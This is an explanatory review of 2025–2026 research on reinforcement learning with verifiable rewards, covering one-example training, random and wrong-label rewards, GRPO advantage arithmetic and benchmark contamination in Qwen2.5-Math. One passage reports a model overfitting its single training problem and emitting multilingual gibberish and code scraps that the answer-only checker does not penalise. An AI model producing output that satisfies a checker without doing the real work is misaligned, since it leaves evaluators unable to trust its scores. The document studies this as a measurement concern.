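# Reasoning gains from one training example, random rewards and contaminated base models

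## The models, the rewards and the tests

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models on tasks, such as maths problems, where a computer program can tell whether an answer is right. The model writes an answer, the program compares it with the known one, and the training algorithm makes answers that pass more likely. RLVR has become a leading way to improve models at mathematics and programming, but in 2025 several groups reported results that fit badly with the obvious explanation of why it works. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on copies of a single problem and raised its score on a standard test of competition mathematics from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems produced the same score. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao,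 Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded answers by coin toss, and a somewhat larger model still gained 21.4 percentage points on that test, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Both results came from Qwen2.5-Math, a family of maths models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Most other models that Shao and colleagues tried gained little from such rewards or got worse.

### From pre-training to the base model

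Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge and varied body of text. Post-training, the last stage, uses far less data on a narrower range of subjects to teach the model to follow instructions or solve problems. RLVR is part of post-training.

Many developers now add a stage between pre-training and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines mid-training as an intermediate phase that mixes general text with more specialised data, often code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions. It is usually longer than post-training and shorter than pre-training. The term has no settled definition, and *OctoThinker* (2025) says it reportedly came from an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang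 and colleagues, 2025), mathematics is among the abilities that developers most often use the stage to strengthen. A model may therefore have been trained on an enormous number of worked maths problems before reinforcement learning begins.

In RLVR studies, the "base model" is the model as it stands before reinforcement learning begins. Strictly, the term means a model with no post-training. Such a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so it may follow a maths problem with another maths problem. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving several base models 500 maths questions with no surrounding instructions and having another model judge whether each response was an answer or a continuation of the text. The Qwen2.5 models tested answered every time, which would not be expected of a base model in the strict sense. DeepSeek-V3-Base,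 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered least often, and Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base model.

Qwen2.5-Math's training partly explains this. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024, *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*) started from the general Qwen2.5 models and continued pre-training them on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical text: web pages, books, code, exam questions, and question-and-answer pairs that an earlier Qwen maths model had written. (They call this pre-training, but by the definition above it looks much like mid-training.) They released the weights of models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Given a few worked examples in the prompt, the 7-billion model scored 55.4% on MATH, a large collection of competition problems. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a general model of similar size, scored 20.3%, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama scored 53.8%.

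Researchers had practical reasons to pick such a model. Early in 2025, DeepSeek showed with DeepSeek-R1-Zero that reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model could produce long, self-correcting chains of reasoning. But its base model had 671 billion parameters, and most groups wanting to reproduce the result needed a far smaller one. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 27 hours on eight graphics processors. The Qwen models also found correct answers more often than the other models the team tested when allowed eight tries per problem. This helps with training because reinforcement learning can only reinforce a correct answer that the model has produced.

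Their scores also rise visibly with training. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with the same settings on about 8,000 problems each. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 63.6% to 80.2% on a 500-problem sample of MATH and from 13.3% to 40.0% on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition. Llama-3.1-8B went from 13.6% to 23.0% on the MATH sample and stayed at zero on the AIME. Llama had the larger gain on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where it went from 39.7% to 79.2%. But someone comparing two training methods on hard problems would see scores change much more with Qwen.

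Because so much RLVR research uses Qwen models, its general conclusions may apply only to that family. Zeng and colleagues warned that Qwen2.5 might not be representative, and Shao and colleagues, who call Qwen the "de facto choice" of open research, recommended checking results on other models. Even so, eight of the nine public RL-trained baselines listed in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) start from a Qwen model or a derivative of one. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) defends its use of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by arguing that a weaker model fails for lack of basic skills and a stronger one leaves too little for training to change. That is a good reason to run a controlled experiment on Qwen, but it doesn't show that the result carries over to Llama.

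### One training step

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on post-training open models. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly took its rewards from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. RLVR replaces that network with a verification function. One step in Wang and colleagues' set-up goes as follows.

1. **Prompt.** The training program assembles a batch of 128 problems, each with an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.
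2. **Rollouts.** The model writes eight complete answers to each problem. Each is called a rollout. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the eight differ.
3. **Answer check.** A program extracts the final answer from each rollout and compares it with the answer on file.
4. **Reward.** A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The working earns nothing, so sound reasoning with a slip in the last line gets the same 0 as nonsense.
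5. **Update.** The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that rollouts with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely.

That makes 1,024 rollouts per step, which Wang and colleagues split into eight successive updates before the model writes fresh ones.

Most of the studies use the same algorithm for the update, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, needs an additional network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and uses the average reward of the other attempts at the same problem as the yardstick. Each rollout gets a number called its advantage:

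A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all rewards in its group. Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of those tokens and a negative one lowers it, and a clip term limits how far a single update can go.

Take a problem on which 2 of 8 rollouts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, which is about +1.73. Each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The two right answers together weigh as much as the six wrong ones, so the advantages in the group add up to zero. Other splits give other values:

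| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none present |

When all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the numerator is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, and implementations add a small constant to it so that the division still works. The advantages come out as zero and the group contributes no signal. Shao and colleagues confirmed the extreme case by setting the reward to 0 for every rollout, and the model did not change. (Some versions of the loss contain other terms, such as a bonus for varied output, and these can move a model even when the rewards are all equal.)

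Training problems therefore need to be ones that the particular model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. The Qwen team, which used GRPO for its own instruction-tuned maths models, kept only problems that an earlier version of the model got right in 2 to 5 of 8 attempts. Among problems with mixed results, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to the very easy and very hard ones. Without the division, a lone right answer among eight would get +0.875 and a right answer in an evenly split group +0.5. With it, they get +2.65 and +1.00, so the first roughly triples while the second only doubles. Liu and colleagues treat this extra weight as a bias and remove the division in their own variant of the algorithm.

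An advantage compares a rollout's reward only with the rewards of other rollouts on the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives this point some emphasis. The formula uses only the rewards, so if a coin toss happened to reward two of the eight rollouts, those two would each get an advantage of +1.73 whatever they contained.

### The tests

Six mathematics benchmarks recur throughout this literature. The last column gives the scores that Wang and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any reinforcement learning.

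| Test | Problems | Origin and level | Untrained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | Sample from the test half of MATH (2021); US high-school competitions, five difficulty levels | 51.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | The AMC 12A and 12B, US competitions for students up to grade 12 | 35.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the round after the AMC | 12.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | The same examination a year later | 6.7% |
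| Minerva Math | 272 | Undergraduate science and mathematics from MIT course materials (2022) | 11.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | English text-only subset of a collection of Olympiad-level problems (2024) | 18.2% |

These starting scores are less reliable than they look. Zeng and colleagues reported a score of 63.6% on MATH-500 for the same model, and Shao and colleagues found that the model's performance is very sensitive to prompt wording.

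The number of problems in a test affects how its gains should be read. One problem is worth 0.2 points on MATH-500 and 3.3 points on an AIME. If a model's true success rate on AIME-type problems were 12%, its score on a set of 30 would typically differ from that rate by about 6 points because of which problems happened to be included. Wang and colleagues ran the AIME and AMC sets eight times each and averaged the results, which reduces the randomness from the model's answers but not the error from having only 30 problems on an AIME.

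Five of the six tests, including the 2023 AMC and the 2024 AIME, predate Qwen2.5-Math, which appeared in September 2024. The MATH test problems had been available to download, with full solutions, for three years by then. Only AIME 2025 is later, and Shao and colleagues note that its questions postdate the knowledge cutoff of every model they used. A benchmark is clean if its problems cannot have been in the model's training data. AIME 2025 is the cleanest of the six tests, but it is also one of the two smallest.

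Scores come in two main forms. Pass@1 is the share of problems the model solves in one attempt, sometimes averaged over several runs. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose one model has a 25% chance of solving each problem, while another always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 25%, but with eight attempts the first reaches about 90% and the second stays at 25%. Training could in principle raise the first model's pass@1 to 90% just by making it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

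### What a higher score can mean

A model that scores higher after RLVR may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may be making better use of abilities it already had. Researchers call the second elicitation. Shao and colleagues think that RLVR at the scale of open research mostly elicits abilities already present in the base model. One sign of elicitation would be that pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k stays the same.

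The improvement may also be in how the model presents its answers. The checker reads only the final answer, so a model that solves a problem but doesn't box its answer, or runs on until it hits the length limit, scores zero. Training that fixes these failures raises the score without improving the mathematics. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain from some of their training problems to this "format fixing", and a similarly large part of the gain from the full training set. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the coin-toss study, writes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that he had long accepted that much small-scale open work on RLVR was partly about formatting.

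The model may instead be recalling the test. If its training data included the problems or their solutions (contamination), reinforcement learning could make it better at retrieving them. Such a gain should shrink or vanish on a benchmark that was not in the training data.

More than one of these can operate in the same training run, and a single before-and-after comparison on MATH-500 cannot separate them. Using correct rewards does not separate them either, because a model trained on perfect labels will also fix its formatting. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that RLVR works in domains with checkable answers, but that claimed gains in reasoning should count as provisional until basic controls are in place. That seems right, largely because of the coin-toss result.

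The question also matters to people who hope to train models on easier tasks with reliable labels and have the skill carry over to tasks too hard for humans to check. If training on one easy problem or with random rewards can produce a similar rise in scores on a hard test, the rise alone is weak evidence that anything in the easy labels carried over.

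## Experiments that train on a single problem

In April 2025, Wang and colleagues cut the RLVR training set for Qwen2.5-Math to one problem and found that most of the benefit remained. If RLVR worked by teaching a model from thousands of correct answers, nearly all of the benefit should have disappeared. Other groups later repeated the experiment on other models and other kinds of problem, with much more mixed results.

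### Choosing the problem

The study began with a random sample of 1,209 problems from DeepScaleR, a public collection of about 40,000 maths problems that draws partly on past AIME and AMC papers. To choose one for training, Wang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the whole sample for 500 steps. They recorded how often the model solved each problem on each pass through the data, then ranked the problems by the variance of this rate across passes. A problem that the model always or never solves has zero variance, while one that it fails early on and solves reliably later has high variance. They expected high-variance problems to be useful because a group of rollouts gives a training signal only when its rewards differ.

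This procedure saves no computing time, because finding the one problem requires training on all 1,209. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that training on one example may need more computation than ordinary training. They present their result as an observation about RLVR, not as a better method.

To train on a single problem, the researchers copied it until it filled the batch of 128. The model answered each copy eight times, so each step produced 1,024 answers to the same problem, and a full run of 2,000 steps produced about two million.

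The top-ranked problem concerns wind on a sail. The pressure P varies jointly as the sail's area A and the cube of the wind's velocity V. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet of sail is 4 pounds. The question asks for the velocity at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds. The solution takes three steps:

1. Write P = kAV³, where k is a constant.
2. Use the first case to find k: 4 = k × 2 × 8³, so k = 1/256.
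3. Use the second case to find V: 32 = (1/256) × 4 × V³, so V³ = 2048 and V is about 12.70.

The answer on file is 12.8, which is slightly wrong.

The base model could already solve nearly all of this problem. It usually got as far as V³ = 2048, then gave varying values for the cube root. Out of 128 sampled answers, 57.8% were 12.7 or 12.70 and 6.3% were 12.8. So the model had almost no mathematics to learn from the problem. If the checker accepted only 12.8, the model began with a success rate of about 6%, and roughly 40% of its groups of eight answers would have contained at least one that was rewarded, which is easily enough to start the training.

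### Results on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B

The rise from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500 came from training on a different problem, ranked 13th, about a line cutting a circle. The base model solved the circle problem in 21.9% of samples. Training on the wind problem raised the MATH-500 score to 72.8%. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the base model scored 17.6%. Training raised that average to 35.0% with the wind problem, 35.7% with the circle problem, 36.6% with both, and 35.9% with the full 1,209 problems.

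Wang and colleagues then trained on a dozen more problems, one at a time, from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. The table shows some of them. Each figure is the run's highest MATH-500 score, so some are a little higher than those above.

| Training problem, by variance rank | Subject | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 36.0% |
| 1st (wind on a sail) | Algebra | 74.0% |
| 11th | Number theory | 64.0% |
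| 13th (line and circle) | Geometry | 74.4% |
| 605th | Precalculus | 71.8% |
| 1,207th (wrong answer on file) | Geometry | 54.0% |
| 1,208th (too hard) | Probability | 45.0% |
| 1,209th | Precalculus | 72.2% |
| All 1,209 problems | Mixed | 75.2% |

Training on a single problem gave final scores between 64.0% and 74.4% for twelve of the fourteen problems. A problem's rank did little to predict where in that range its score fell. The lowest-ranked problem gave the third-best result, ahead of several ranked near the top. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their ranking criterion is the best one, and these results suggest that, on this model, the criterion mattered less than avoiding problems the model could never get right.

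The model almost never earned a reward on the two problems that worked poorly as training examples. The problem ranked 1,207th was labeled with the wrong answer, 4/5 instead of 2/3, and the one ranked 1,208th was too difficult for the model. Training on them still produced gains of 18 and 9 points, respectively, which are very unlikely to have come from learning the right answers to those problems.

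The subject of the training problem didn't matter much either. Every problem raised scores in all seven MATH-500 subjects, except the two poor performers, which lowered the score in intermediate algebra. Training on a number theory problem did not reliably give the best number theory score. The 11th-ranked problem, which is number theory, led to a score of 66.1% in that subject, while the 605th, which is precalculus, led to 82.3%. Training on the circle problem also helped somewhat outside mathematics, raising the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%. Training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%.

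In one comparison, training on a single problem helped more when the problem required some working. Wang and colleagues cut the wind problem down to its last step, asking only for the cube root of 2048. The model tends to get this step wrong, so if the benefit came from learning the mathematics, the shortened problem should have kept it. But the average score was 30.0% after training on the shortened problem, compared with 35.0% for the full one, and only slightly above the score from rewarding format alone. They suggest that the full problem leaves room for more varied reasoning. Training on many of the less effective single problems also gave MATH-500 scores close to the format-only result.

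### Results on other models

Training on one problem looks less impressive next to training on the full set for models other than Qwen2.5-Math's base models. The next table gives Wang and colleagues' averages over the six benchmarks, with the wind problem as the single example. The last column divides the gain from one problem by the gain from all 1,209.

| Model | Untrained | One problem | 1,209 problems | Share of full gain |
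|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6% | 37.1% | 38.2% | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% | 65% |

For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the single problem added 1.5 points and the full set of 1,209 added only 2.3. One problem roughly matched the full set here mainly because both gains were small, and the 0.8-point difference between them doesn't tell us much. On MATH-500 alone, the model went from 40.8% to 45.8% with one problem, 43.2% with the full set, and 49.4% with the wind and circle problems together. Training was also unstable, and almost every Llama run began to get worse before step 200.

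The Instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been through the Qwen team's own post-training, including reinforcement learning, scored 35.6% before any one-example training. The base version reached about the same level, between 35.0% and 35.7%, after two million attempts at one question. Training the Instruct model on the same problem added just 1.5 points. Both results fit the idea that one-example training draws out an ability the model already has, so it adds little when earlier training has already done so.

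DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had learned to write long chains of reasoning by imitating a larger model. Its score began to fall after about 100 steps of training on one problem but kept improving for longer with four or sixteen, and it reached 47.9% with sixteen. Training on sixteen problems also came close to matching the full set on Qwen2.5-Math-7B (42.5%) and on the general Qwen2.5-1.5B (21.0%). The best-supported finding across these models is therefore that a very small set can produce most of the gain from a larger one, which is a bit weaker than the headline claim about a single example.

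### Improvement after the problem is solved

When the model trained on only the wind problem or only the circle problem, its training accuracy came close to 100% before step 100, but its test scores kept rising. The six-test average gained another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the wind problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the circle problem. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization. They did not see it with the full set, where training accuracy was still short of its ceiling after 2,000 steps and test scores had stopped improving around step 1,000.

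The model eventually overfit the wind problem, but its answers to test problems stayed readable. After about 1,400 steps, or some 1.4 million attempts, its answers to the wind problem began to deteriorate. By step 1,860 they mixed the correct calculation with long stretches of meaningless text in several languages and scraps of program code. The checker reads only the final answer, so this text was not penalized. The model still scored 74% on MATH-500 at that step. On a test question asking for the roots of a cubic equation, the untrained model had repeated a single word and given no answer, whereas the step-1,860 model worked through the question in ordinary prose and tried a method it had not used at step 1,300. Words such as "recheck" and "recalculate" also became more common in its test answers late in training.

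When all eight rollouts in a group are right, every advantage is zero, so a model that always solves its only problem should stop learning. Wang and colleagues answer that the model still fails occasionally. Their loss includes an entropy term, a bonus for spreading probability over more possible next tokens, which keeps the model's answers varied enough that a few are wrong. If the model is right 99.5% of the time, about 4% of groups contain at least one error, or around five of the 128 groups in a step. A lone wrong answer among eight has an advantage of −2.65, so these rare failures are weighted heavily. Measurements support this part of the account, since the gradient from the reward stayed above zero long after step 100.

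It is less clear why penalising rare mistakes on a sail problem should improve answers to other questions. Wang and colleagues conjecture, without a rigorous analysis, that the entropy term pushes the model to try new ways of reasoning, while the reward suppresses those that fail on the sail problem, which the model can already solve. In support of this, test scores barely improved after step 150 when they removed the entropy term. Restoring it added 2.3 points to the average, and sampling more randomly during training added another 0.8.

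### Which part of the loss matters

The late improvement resembles grokking, in which a neural network memorises its training data, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly begins to generalise. Grokking depends heavily on regularisation, especially weight decay, which shrinks the network's parameters a little at each update. If the gains from one-example training were a form of grokking, removing weight decay should reduce them.

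Wang and colleagues tested this by switching parts of the loss on and off while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the wind problem. The policy-gradient term carries the reward, and the KL term penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. The loss also includes weight decay and an entropy term.

| Active terms | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8% |
| Weight decay and KL | 39.0% |
| Policy gradient | 71.8% |
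| Policy gradient and weight decay | 71.4% |
| Policy gradient, weight decay and KL | 70.8% |
| Policy gradient and entropy | 75.6% |
| All four | 74.8% |

(The first row is above 36.0% because the training software saves the model at a different numerical precision. The saved but untrained copy scored 39.6%.)

The policy-gradient term alone accounts for most of the rise. Weight decay and the KL penalty change the score by a point or less, which is five questions or fewer. This is good evidence against grokking. The timing doesn't fit grokking either, because test scores rose steeply near the start, not after a long delay.

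The entropy term adds about four points on top of the other three terms. Tripling its coefficient lowered the score slightly, to 73.6%, and Wang and colleagues warn that too large a value can make training unstable. The term can also raise the score by itself, without any reward, so the reward may not account for all of the gain in the last row.

### Changing the answer on file

The recorded answer to the wind problem was slightly wrong, so Wang and colleagues tried other answers. They trained the same model with all four terms and changed only the number that the checker would accept.

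- With 12.8, the original, MATH-500 reached 74.8%.
- With 12.7, the correct value to one decimal place, it reached 73.4%.
- With an arbitrary large number that the model would never guess, it reached 64.4%.
- With 4, a wrong answer that the base model sometimes gives, it reached 57.0%.

The first two differ by only seven questions, and the correct label did slightly better on AIME 2024, so they are best treated as equal. A small error in the label does no visible harm. This makes sense because a rollout that ends in 12.8 has usually derived V³ = 2048 correctly and gone wrong only in taking the cube root, so the reward still reinforces mostly correct reasoning.

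A label of 4 is different because it is nowhere near the cube root of 2048, so the model has to contradict its own calculation to earn the reward. During training, it learned to give this wrong answer. It ended more than seven points below the run with the unguessable number, in which no answer could earn a reward and the policy-gradient term therefore provided no signal. Consistently rewarding a wrong answer to one problem thus led to worse results than giving no reward.

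The unguessable label still produced a gain of 28 points over the untrained model, nearly three-quarters of the 39-point gain from the original label, even though no answer in that run earned a reward. Training on the label of 4 led the model to answer its training problem incorrectly, yet raised its score by 21 points, from 36% to 57%. A rise of that size therefore does not by itself show that the model learned mathematics from the problem.

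Wrong labels in the larger set did less harm than one might expect. When Wang and colleagues replaced 60% of the 1,209 answers with random wrong ones, the model still reached 71.8%. With 90% replaced, it reached only 67.8%, below the 72.8% from training on the wind problem alone, even though about 120 labels were still correct.

### Replications on other models and tasks

Shao and colleagues ran one-example training on ten models, for 100 steps each, as a side test in their study of faulty rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 26.0 points on MATH-500, close to the 29.1 it gained from correct rewards on a full data set. The Qwen models generally improved, but the Llama models and the OLMo models, whose training data is public, often gained nothing. The two papers share authors, so this isn't a fully independent replication, but the mixed results are not especially favorable to the original finding.

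In *Mirage or Method?*, a separate group (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied when one problem is enough. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On MATH-500, RLVR raised Qwen's score from 40.8% to 65.2% with a single problem chosen by the variance method, and to 71.0% with a full training set. RLVR on the full set also raised Llama's score, from 32.5% to 38.6%, but with the single problem the score slipped to 30.3%.

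Wu and colleagues also conclude that careful selection of the training problem has limited impact. Training Qwen on one randomly chosen problem gave 58.7% on MATH-500, and training on another gave 63.0%. The second slightly outscored the selected problem on the AMC and AIME. Their conclusion seems fair, though the selected problem's lead of 6.5 points over the worse random one on MATH-500 is not trivial. Wang and colleagues had found a smaller advantage on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where their sixteen top-ranked problems averaged 42.5% and sixteen random ones averaged 40.2%.

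The study also tested logic. On SynLogic, a collection of 35 types of synthetic puzzle, full training raised Qwen from 1.5% to 42.6% and Llama from 0.8% to 21.0%, while training on a single puzzle never took either model above 2.4%. But on the Operation questions in another test, KOR-Bench, training on a single puzzle raised Qwen from 27.2% to 69.2% and Llama from 60.4% to 69.2%. Wu and colleagues explain the pattern by what each model could do before training, measured by pass@k. In their account, one example was enough where a model could already find the answer given enough attempts. Otherwise it needed the full data set. On this view, the same rule explains the difference between Qwen and Llama in mathematics, and Llama also benefits from one example on tasks it can already sometimes solve.

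A weakness of the SynLogic comparison is that the puzzle chosen by the selection method had an initial success rate of zero, so it could provide no signal until the model found the answer by chance. Wu and colleagues therefore added two easier puzzles, which Qwen solved in 5 and 1 of 16 attempts. Both models learned these within a few dozen steps and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on the remaining types. In contrast, Wang and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math on one geometry problem improved its performance in algebra, number theory and every other subject in MATH-500. The simplest explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math already had skills across all those subjects, while neither model trained on SynLogic had much skill at most of the puzzles.

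### A problem designed to teach several subjects

In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (January 2026), Li, Huang and colleagues asked whether training on a specially written problem could work better than training on one from an existing collection. They call the approach polymath learning. They had several strong models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, write problems that combine physics, chemistry and biology, and kept answers the models reached jointly. Another model then listed the mathematical skills each problem required. Li and colleagues chose the problem with the broadest range of skills and named it Synthetic Prime.

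The problem is to find the minimum number of photons needed to break every hydrogen bond in a short piece of DNA with 11 base pairs, given the number of bonds in each kind of pair, the energy of a bond, and the wavelength of the light. The correct answer is 3, but the label is 2. The 30 bonds need about 9.963 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and two photons supply about 9.939 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is about 0.25% too little. Two photons are therefore not enough, since the instructions are to treat every value as exact. As with the sail problem, training still produced a large gain even though the label was slightly wrong.

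Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 128 copies of this problem for 140 steps, with 16 rollouts per copy. They compared this with training on the MATH data set and on 1,389 problems selected from that set. The scores below are for mathematics and for the average of eight subject groups, most of them outside mathematics.

| Training data | Mathematics | Eight-group average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 6.4% |
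| MATH | 37.2% | 19.5% |
| 1,389 selected MATH problems | 38.0% | 25.0% |
| One prealgebra problem from MATH | 38.0% | 29.2% |
| Synthetic Prime | 38.3% | 30.8% |

In mathematics, training on one problem worked about as well as training on thousands. Synthetic Prime did better in the other subjects, where the larger sets are at a disadvantage because they contain only mathematics. A comparison with thousands of science problems would better test whether one well-designed example can replace a large set.

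The average also starts suspiciously low. The untrained model scored 5.1% in biology, which is worse than guessing on typical multiple-choice questions, so the checker probably couldn't read many of its answers. Showing the model one worked prealgebra example, without any training, raised its biology score to 40.3%. Synthetic Prime raised it to 54.2%. Much of the apparent gain in biology is therefore possible without teaching the model any biology or updating its weights.

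Li and colleagues attribute the differences between problems to the range of skills involved, particularly in algebra and precalculus. The evidence for this is thin, because most single problems worked about equally well on this model. Six of the seven ordinary MATH problems they tried gave averages between 27.6% and 29.2%, within about three points of Synthetic Prime. The seventh, a geometry problem, averaged 23.8% and lowered the mathematics score from 20.4% to 15.5%.

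*Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026) reports a weaker result for one-example training, using a baseline called "One-Shot RL". On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this baseline averaged 43.5%, compared with 37.8% before training and 49.6% with GRPO on the full data, so it achieved about half of the full-data gain. It also often stopped improving early. The paper attributes this to updates based on a single response. That description does not match 1,024 rollouts per step, so the baseline may not be the same method.

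These two papers date from 2026, but their Qwen experiments use Qwen2.5 models from 2024, so they don't show how one-example training would affect newer models that have already had extensive reinforcement learning. The nearest evidence comes from the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which gained only 1.2 points on MATH-500 from training on the wind problem.

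## Experiments that train on random, wrong or self-generated rewards

One-example training removes nearly all the problems but usually keeps a reward that is at least close to right. Shao and colleagues instead kept a large set of problems and made the reward worse in stages, until it no longer depended on the answer. Their paper first appeared in June 2025, and they revised it in February 2026 for ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

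### Five rewards on one model

In the main comparison, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR problems with GRPO. At each step, the model answered 64 problems 16 times each, and every answer received a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm split these 1,024 answers into eight updates. The loss had no KL penalty and no entropy bonus, so the entropy effect that Wang and colleagues saw in one-example training can't explain the results.

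The untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. The last two columns of the table give the gain over that score, in percentage points.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain at step 150 | Gain at step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | An answer that matches the correct label | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | An answer that matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 samples | 27.0 | 27.1 |
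| Incorrect label | An answer that matches a label known to be wrong | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, with probability 0.5 | 15.6 | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer with something inside a box | 22.0 | 13.8 |

To get incorrect labels, Shao and colleagues took the untrained model's majority-vote answer to every training problem and kept only the problems where that answer was wrong. The labels are therefore mistakes that this particular model tends to make. An arbitrary wrong number would almost never match a rollout, so it would give almost no signal. This selection also means that the incorrect-label run used different problems from the other runs.

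The two-point gap between ground-truth and majority-vote rewards is ten questions out of 500, too few to show that either is better. The gap between ground-truth and random rewards is 7.7 points, or about 38 questions, and is unlikely to be due entirely to chance in the choice of test questions.

The order of the bottom two rows depends on when training stops. Halfway through, the format reward led the random reward by more than six points. From there to the end of training, the format reward lost about eight points and the random reward gained nearly six. Lambert's post for Interconnects, which describes an earlier version of the experiment, also has the format reward ahead, with a gain of 19.8 points compared with 15.8 for random rewards and 24.6 for ground truth. The final column therefore doesn't establish that random rewards work better than format rewards. The other three rewards keep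 the same order in all of these comparisons.

Results on other tests are less clear. The first version of the paper reports AMC gains of 13.8, 24.1 and 21.4 points for format, incorrect and random rewards. These are exactly its MATH-500 figures, so they look like a copying error, although the paper describes the trend on the two tests as similar. On AIME 2024, ground-truth rewards added 15.3 points, and format, incorrect and random rewards each added about 10, or roughly three problems out of 30. Most of the gains from spurious rewards disappeared on AIME 2025.

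The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved with every reward, but the random reward took more than 100 steps to help and added only 4.9 points on the AMC. Shao and colleagues suspect that larger models retain more from pre-training that such rewards can bring out.

### Why wrong labels might help

Random rewards are equally likely to go to right and wrong answers. Incorrect labels should in theory be worse, because they never reward a right answer and do reward some wrong ones. Shao and colleagues offer two guesses about why the score still rises.

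One guess is that many wrong labels, like the slightly wrong one on the sail problem, are close to the right answer, so the reward reinforces reasoning that is mostly correct. The other guess is that a wrong label works partly as a format reward, because the checker can match an answer only if the model finishes its working and states a result in a readable form.

The format guess can't be the whole explanation, because the format reward itself produced a final gain of only 13.8 points. The guess that wrong labels help because they are close to the right answer is more plausible. Wang and colleagues' runs with altered labels give it some support, since a label far from the right answer helped much less than a close one, though it still raised the score.

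### Other reward probabilities

The gain from random rewards does not require a probability of 0.5. Shao and colleagues repeated the run with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and each time the model eventually gained 15 to 20 points on MATH-500, though the speed varied with the probability. Accuracy fluctuated for a while before it rose, then stayed high. Only a probability of zero left the model unchanged, as the formula for the advantage predicts.

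The run at 0.001 is the most striking, because almost no rollout earned a reward. The chance that at least one of 16 rollouts receives a reward is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%, so with 64 problems per step, about one problem per step produces any signal. In that problem's group, the rewarded rollout gets an advantage of about +3.87 and the other fifteen get about −0.26 each. The model therefore reached a similar score with roughly one sixty-fourth as many groups producing a signal, and the rewards in those groups contained no information about mathematics.

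Shao and colleagues repeated the run with different random seeds to check whether the rise came from a single lucky sequence of coin tosses. With the standard algorithm, the gains were consistent. The first version of their paper left the exact mechanism open. The revised version puts more weight on an asymmetry in how GRPO clips large updates.

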